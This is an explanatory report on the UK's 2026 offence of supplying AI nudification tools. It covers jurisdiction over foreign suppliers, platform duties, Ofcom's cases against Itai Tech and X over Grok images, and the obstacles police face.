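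Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservatives, called the power "the mother of all Henry VIII powers" at the bill's last Lords stage, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. A Henry VIII power lets ministers change an Act of Parliament by regulations, without a new Act, and Davies complained that parliamentarians would have no say over the changes.

Peers had also backed making it an offence to create or provide a chatbot that can produce illegal content (House of Commons Library, 2026). Jones opposed these amendments by Kidron, arguing that they would miss image generators and AI toys and that regulation was more proportionate than criminal law. One MP objected that the government's plan dealt with harmful content only after it appeared, and said that aircraft designers do not wait for a crash before thinking about safety. That criticism has some force for fake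 nudes, because removing a picture does not help a woman whose colleagues have already seen it.

The power does not bind any chatbot until ministers make regulations. Jones promised that the government would report to Parliament on its progress by the end of 2026. On 2 December the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) listed "closing loopholes on unregulated chatbots" among the actions the government had already taken. It mentioned no regulations, so the phrase may refer only to the power.

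### Objections and the call for evidence

Hardly anyone in these debates argued that the ban was too wide. Kendall's Conservative shadow supported the government's position on nudification tools and asked only that enforcement of the law on AI images be proportionate. There was little sign of opposition from developers, civil-liberties groups or adult performers, though each had grounds to object. An open-source developer could face prison because of someone else's view of what his model is for. Defendants have to prove that they took reasonable steps, a burden that civil-liberties lawyers often dislike. A performer who sold fans a tool for making fake nudes of her would be supplying a generator, and might have to prove that she had done everything reasonable to stop them from using it on other women.

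The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, which opened on 2 December 2026 and runs for eight weeks, covers a wider range of images. They include real, altered, synthetic and avatar-based images, intimate or not, that are used to degrade, threaten or otherwise harm women and girls. Section 66I applies only to generators of intimate images, so a tool that added bruises and a gag to a photograph of a clothed woman, as in some of the pictures on X, would probably fall outside it. The call for evidence also covers the technology that facilitates the abuse, but it does not propose a new ban on tools. If ministers decide to outlaw such pictures, they will have to choose again between punishing only the people who make them and punishing the suppliers of the tools as well.

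## Whether the ban can reach providers abroad

A nudification business needs no office, staff or bank account in the UK. Its owner can register a company in a country that publishes little about company ownership, leave their name off the site, and move to a new web address when somebody blocks the old one. Customers can switch just as easily, since many rivals sell the same service for a few dollars. One concern is that the ban will catch a few British amateurs and send their customers to foreign sellers. SWGfL asked about overseas providers when it responded to the strategy, and Ofcom has met the problem in its other work. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's director for online safety, Oliver Griffiths (2026), wrote that some services had "deliberately structured themselves to try and avoid enforcement action".

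The small British share of the market complicates this argument. If only about 2% of a foreign seller's visitors come from the UK, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's figures suggest, losing them will not put the seller out of business. But the seller would also lose little by blocking British users, and may prefer that to risking a fine or an arrest. The ban could therefore make the tools harder to reach in the UK while leaving the worldwide trade about as large as before. It would not protect a British woman from someone in another country uploading her photograph.

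Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told MPs on 14 April 2026 that the new offence and the Online Safety Act would together "deliver an effective ban", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief.

### How far the offence extends

Courts in England and Wales can generally try people only for crimes committed there. Section 72 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* is an exception, and IICSA's *Children Outside the United Kingdom Phase 2 Investigation Report*, from the public inquiry into child sexual abuse, describes it as a way to prosecute people who abuse children abroad. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds the supply offence to the crimes that section 72 covers. It also extends the rule for UK nationals to companies and associations formed under UK law. The result depends on who the supplier is:

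| Supplier acting outside the UK | Can a court in England and Wales convict? |
|---|---|
| UK national | Yes, even if the act is legal where it took place |
| Company or association formed under UK law | Yes, on the same terms |
| UK resident of another nationality | Only if the act is also a crime where it took place |
| Foreigner who later becomes a UK national or resident | Only if the act was also a crime where it took place |
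| Foreign company | Section 72 does not apply |

"UK national" includes British overseas territories citizens and British Nationals (Overseas), so the offence can apply to people who have never lived in Britain.

The rule for residents matters only for what they do abroad. A French citizen who runs a nudification site from his flat in London acts in England and commits the offence. If he did the same work from a country where it was legal, he would have an answer to the charge. But the court would assume that the act was a crime there unless he served a notice giving his reasons for saying it was not and requiring the prosecution to prove that it was. In the Crown Court, the judge decides the point without the jury. Liz Kendall called the ban "world-leading", and the fewer other countries have made the same conduct a crime, the more often residents will be able to use this answer.

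The wording also seems to leave a gap inside the UK. Section 66I creates an offence in England and Wales, and section 72 extends it to acts outside the United Kingdom, but a developer who builds a tool in Glasgow acts in neither place. If he sold it to someone in Leeds, prosecutors would have to argue, as with a foreign firm, that the sale took place in England.

### Three suppliers

The ban most easily reaches a company such as one in Manchester that rents servers in another country. Its staff make and offer the tool in England, so the location of the computers hardly matters. Even if it moved all its work overseas, it would still commit the offence because it is a UK company. Any director who consented to the offence or connived in it would also be guilty, and the section on directors has no nationality requirement. A foreigner who sets up a UK company to make his site look respectable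 therefore takes a real legal risk, although a court might hesitate to convict a director who had never come to the country. The company could also be convicted and fined, but a fine would achieve little if it had no money.

Under section 72, a British developer who lives abroad is also guilty, even if local law allows what he does. Police can arrest him if he comes home. Otherwise the UK would have to request his extradition, which countries usually grant only if the conduct is a crime in both places. If he sold the tool through a foreign company, that company would commit no offence by acting abroad, so prosecutors would probably have to prove what he had personally made, offered or supplied.

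The hardest case is a foreign firm with no British owners, staff or property that sells an image to a man in Leeds. Section 72 does not cover it, so the prosecution would have to show that the firm committed the offence in England. The Act has no rule on where a supply takes place. English courts can try some cross-border crimes when a substantial part of the conduct happens in England, and prosecutors could argue that the customer saw the offer, paid and received the service in Leeds. The firm would reply that it ran its software in its own country and that the customer approached it. It could add that Parliament listed which suppliers the offence covers when they act abroad and left out foreign companies.

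The prosecution would have a stronger argument for jurisdiction over a firm that bought advertisements aimed at British users or set its prices in pounds than over one that had merely failed to block British users. Even if a court accepted jurisdiction, police would still need to identify the people behind the firm and obtain evidence from abroad, and extradition would be unlikely if the firm's own country had no such offence. A customer in England is much easier to prosecute, because he is within the jurisdiction and the creation offence covers orders placed with sellers abroad.

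### Social media, search engines and app stores

Foreign sellers often find customers through companies that the UK can regulate. Jones told MPs that once the supply offence was in force, social media services would have to take down content that supplies nudification tools, and search engines would have to make results linked to the tools less visible. These duties could do more than prosecuting a seller to keep a teenager from coming across a tool in an advertisement or on the first page of a search.

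How much they require depends on whether the supply offence is a priority offence. There are more than 130 priority offences, according to Ofcom's *Protecting people online from self-harm content and cyberflashing* (2026). Services must assess the risk of each one occurring, take steps to reduce that risk, and quickly remove illegal content when they learn of it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) names the creation offence and several new pornography offences among those that the Crime and Policing Act makes priorities, but does not name the supply offence. Jones also spoke of taking content down, not of preventing it from appearing, which suggests the supply offence is not a priority offence.

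If so, a platform that removes an advertisement after a complaint may have done enough, and the seller can post it again from another account. This is a serious weakness because sellers advertised openly on Facebook and Instagram in 2025. The creation offence partly makes up for it because it is a priority offence, and services have to manage the risk that people will use them to commit priority offences. A man who orders a fake nude of a colleague from a bot in a messaging app is committing the creation offence, so the app's owner has a reason to look for such bots before anyone complains. Ministers could also add the supply offence to the list of priority offences, as they recently did with other offences.

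The Crime and Policing Act also requires social media services to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report, and search engines to stop people from finding it within the same time, wherever the tool that made it came from. If a company disobeys an Ofcom order to comply with its duties on intimate images, that failure is a crime. On 9 September Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. These rules help a victim whose picture is on a large platform, but they do not stop a foreign site from making the picture.

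Glitch, a charity that campaigns against online abuse, wanted the ban to include app stores. Jones did not mention app stores in her account of the new duties. The supply offence might still apply, since a store that offers a nudification app is arguably offering to supply it. The store would rely on the protection for hosts, but if it had reviewed and approved an app with an "undress" button, it would struggle to claim that it did not know what the app did. Apple and Google also have far more to lose in Britain than an anonymous developer. However, pressure on them would work only against apps, because websites and messaging bots do not depend on their stores.

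Payment companies are less directly involved, because processing a customer's card does not obviously amount to making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool. If a payment firm knew what the payments were for, prosecutors might consider the general law on assisting crime. Otherwise, the main way to make it stop serving a seller is a court order under the Online Safety Act.

### Ofcom's powers and the one nudification case

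Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can also ask a court to order payment firms or advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it in the UK. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that a court may make such an order only where it is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK.

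These powers depend on a breach of the Online Safety Act, and supplying a nudification tool is not automatically one. A site that turns a customer's photograph into a fake nude, without letting users share pictures with one another, is neither a social network nor a search engine, so its main duty under the Act is to keep children away from the pornography it produces. A foreign site with proper age checks might therefore commit the supply offence and still give Ofcom no ground for a blocking order. For now this problem is mostly theoretical. Hardly any of the sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined checked users' ages, so Ofcom could probably act against many of them.

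It has already used the age-check duty against one nudification site, run by Itai Tech Ltd. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records how the case went:

- **9 May 2025:** Ofcom opened the investigation.
- **24 June 2025:** It formally demanded information from the company, which did not answer in time.
- **17 September 2025:** It issued a provisional decision, after which the company sent the information.
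- **20 November 2025:** It imposed fines of £50,000 for the missing age checks and £5,000 for the late answer.
- **15 January 2026:** It closed the case. The company had paid and was blocking UK users.

The company began blocking UK users shortly after the investigation opened, about six months before any penalty, and Ofcom (2025) took this into account when it set the fine. This is the best evidence that a provider may leave the British market under fairly light pressure. But the company controls the block and could lift it, so Ofcom said it would keep monitoring the site. Ofcom also fined the company for failing to check users' ages, not for undressing women. The company could have met that duty and kept the site open to British adults.

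Most companies that Ofcom has fined have not paid. Griffiths told the Lords committee that by 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total, including £55,000 from Itai Tech. Most of the early cases involved small overseas services. If a company has no assets in the UK, Ofcom has to find the people or property behind it abroad and may need a foreign court to recognise a British judgment.

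A site can change its behaviour without paying its fine, so unpaid fines do not prove that enforcement has failed. On 4 September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000, and the site introduced age checks. The £135,000 that Griffiths reported as paid a month later was too small to include that fine. A better test of enforcement against a nudification tool is whether people in Britain can still use it.

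Ofcom's bigger problem is keeping a site closed. It can start the court process only while a site is in breach, so a provider that blocks British users avoids a court order even if it ignores its fine and could reopen the next day. Griffiths asked for the power to seek orders against such sites in advance, and against companies solely for not paying their fines. He also wanted the law to say expressly that one order can be extended to copies of a site at new addresses without another court hearing. An interim order now needs nearly as much evidence as a full one, so he proposed a lower threshold for urgent cases. He suggested that Parliament might also let Ofcom order urgent action itself. In making these requests, Griffiths came close to conceding the sceptics' point about sellers who keep moving, at least under the present law.

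### The investigation of X

Ofcom does not have to search for X, which has a known owner and a large business to protect. It opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, after reports that people were using Grok to make and share sexualised pictures on the site. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risk of illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material.

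During the investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to restrict, and X fixed this immediately. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and on 14 October Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making a finding, but kept the part about illegal content. At the start of December the investigation was still open, and Ofcom had not announced a provisional decision or a fine.

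Ofcom's investigation of X has gone nearly eleven months without a decision, which is a long time for the women in the pictures. X did restrict Grok's image tools within two days of the investigation opening, but public anger and pressure from ministers were also strong that week, so the change cannot be credited to Ofcom alone. The case also concerns X's duties as a social network, so a decision against the company would not establish that Grok is an illegal nudification tool.

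Authorities in the United States have begun to act against the same business. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X and the company that makes Grok on 23 November, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The states allege that executives allowed sexual deepfakes to win users from other chatbots, and Virginia also alleges that the defendants removed standard safeguards. The cases have only started, but American states can pursue an American company without extradition or having to enforce a British judgment abroad. If they win, British women could benefit from changes to Grok without a British court order. Small sellers who hide their identities would be much less exposed to such lawsuits.

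### What police can do

In several cases, police failed to identify or prosecute a suspect for using Grok to make the pictures, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice as X Fails To Hand Over* (2026). The users were anonymous, X did not provide the information investigators needed, and some suspects were overseas. None of these cases tested the supply offence. Police investigating a foreign supplier would probably face the same obstacles, and the supplier would probably have planned for them.

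Forces also have a growing number of individual victims to help. The Revenge Porn Helpline's cases rose from 521 in 2015 to 22,264 in 2024, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse*. The council expects the new law on creating deepfakes to bring more reports. Detectives have an obvious reason to put a case with a known victim and a local suspect ahead of a site with no named owner. But a single supplier may have thousands of customers, so pursuing suppliers seems a job more for a national team than for local forces. The Home Office published its guidance for police three and a half months after the supply offence came into force.

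It may also be hard to find out how often the offence is used against people who acted abroad. The National Crime Agency kept some data on section 72, but IICSA found that the Ministry of Justice, the Home Office, the Crown Prosecution Service and the National Police Chiefs' Council did not collate national statistics on prosecutions under it, because it extends other offences rather than creating one. Unless that has changed, conviction statistics could show that someone supplied a nudification tool without showing whether they did so from abroad.

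Displacement is even harder to measure. Itai Tech's site was blocking British users by the time Ofcom closed its case in January 2026, and less than three months later the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach 163 sites from the UK. The Itai Tech site's former customers had plenty of alternatives, but nobody has published figures on how many used one. Some may have given up, particularly those who were only curious. To measure displacement, researchers would need to follow British traffic across the whole market, including new addresses and messaging bots, before and after a site withdrew.
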